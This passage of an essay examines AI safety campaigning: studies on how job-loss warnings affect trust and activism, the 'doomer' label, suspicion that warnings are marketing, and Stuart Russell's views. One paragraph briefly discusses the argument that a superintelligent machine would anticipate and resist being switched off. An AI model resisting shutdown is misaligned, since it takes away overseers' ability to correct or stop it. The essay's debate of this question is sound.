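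ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* calls the effect "very large" but gives no figure, so it is hard to judge how much a campaign would need to worry about it. Europeans' average answer about jobs was 3.16 on a five-point scale, only slightly above the neutral midpoint of 3, though the article describes it as well above. The survey dates from 2021, before most people had used a chatbot.

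Another limit of the design is that both groups read a forecast, so the difference between them could mean that bad news about jobs lowers trust, that good news raises it, or some of each. The study doesn't show how the job-loss message compares with no message, which a campaigner would want to know. Participants also answered soon after reading a single description, whereas a real campaign would repeat its message for months and suggest a response.

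Even so, the result agrees with that of Battiston and colleagues, who did include a group that read nothing. Their pessimistic statement about jobs made people want more government intervention but didn't make them more willing to act. Together, the experiments suggest that a campaign about job loss could persuade people that someone should restrain AI while leaving fewer of them willing to push for it. This would hurt a safety campaign more than most, because a company can ignore a worried public that doesn't vote on the issue, and Jain's survey suggests that hardly anyone does yet.

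The campaign might also gain support for the wrong policies. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 and grouped them by how they expected AI to affect the economy. The largest group (37.5%) expected it to replace workers' skills, lower wages and give customers worse products at higher prices. Another 33.5% expected it mostly to make workers better at their jobs. The rest expected little change or didn't know.

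The first group was more likely than the second to want to tax and regulate AI, which would suit a safety campaign. It was also more likely to want less immigration, which doesn't make AI safer, and less likely to choose education and retraining. Borwein and colleagues note that politicians exploited earlier waves of automation by blaming trade and migrants for the lost jobs. A campaign that frightens people about work can't easily control whom they blame. Even a tax on automation wouldn't stop a company from training a dangerous model if it paid the tax.

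A campaigner who expects AI to take most people's jobs should still say so, even if the forecast lowers people's trust in parliament. To limit the damage, the researchers recommend telling people that the effect of AI on work isn't predetermined and that democratic choices can shape it, according to the University of Vienna, where two of them work. Their experiments didn't test that message. A follow-up could give all participants the same warning about jobs, tell half of them about a bill that their representative will soon vote on, and compare how many in each group contact the representative. The same test would be useful for warnings about extinction, which could make people feel at least as helpless.

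### Status among those who argue about AI safety

Each side of the AI safety debate also uses arguments about status to explain why the other won't listen. According to Sun, "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, suggesting a pessimist with no initiative who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. She says people there admire those who build something disruptive and boast about it, and cites companies with slogans such as "Cheat on everything".

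Sun thinks the label "doomer" matters mainly because very few people have the skill to work on the most advanced AI. If ambitious graduates think caution is for losers, more of them will choose to make AI more capable and fewer will work on making it safe. She says "doomer" has been an effective insult in Washington too. This is a serious problem for Miller's forecast, which depends on people being ashamed of building AI. The public may well despise the work, but a young engineer is more likely to care what her colleagues and friends think, and they may respect her less if she refuses to do it. However, Sun thinks technical safety research suffers less from the label, partly because respected pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI's dangers.

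The insult does contain an argument. People have predicted disaster from many new technologies, and most of those technologies made life better, so there is some reason to doubt another such prediction. But the history of technology is mainly evidence about dangers that people survived and corrected. When steam boilers exploded, engineers and governments responded with better designs and inspections, and the Industrial Revolution continued. This history doesn't refute the view that people might not survive the first serious failure of a superhuman AI. It also shows that people can ask for inspections without wanting to give up the technology.

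Critics of the industry, more than its admirers, charge that warnings about AI are marketing. In the Politico poll, 26% thought AI leaders talk about human extinction to make their products seem more powerful or important. Sun says that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask, "But isn't it just marketing?" She attributes this to their experience with cryptocurrency, which was promoted as world-changing and produced a lot of fraud.

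The suspicion that warnings are hype is reasonable when a company is the only source for a claim about its own model, but much less so for the safety argument in general, since many people who make that argument have nothing to sell. Sun checks for hype by asking academics, officials, both political parties and independent experts as well as companies. When most of them agree about a danger, as she says they do about cyberattacks and biological weapons, it probably isn't hype. Calling for a slowdown is also an odd way to sell a product. A company in the lead might gain if its rivals slowed down too, but its warning could still be true.

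In a 2019 essay, the computer scientist and safety advocate Stuart Russell explained AI researchers' objections to safety arguments as a natural defensive reaction, perhaps combined with a lack of imagination about what a superintelligent machine could do. This resembles the status-threat explanation, except that the people who feel threatened are the ones building AI. A researcher who has spent thirty years trying to make machines intelligent may lose her standing as a pioneer, and be seen as a menace, if others come to believe that success might be a catastrophe.

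Russell also answered the objections themselves. He replied to the suggestion that people could simply switch a dangerous machine off by saying that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that too. A sceptical researcher can answer him in the same way, for example by arguing that nothing in how present systems work would lead them to resist being switched off. Her field's long history of failed predictions may also give her a better reason for doubt than wounded pride.

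Russell's explanation can be tested. If researchers object mainly to protect their standing, they should take warnings more seriously after they retire or move to another field, when they have less to protect. A test would need to ask the same researchers before and after they leave, since some leave because the warnings have convinced them.
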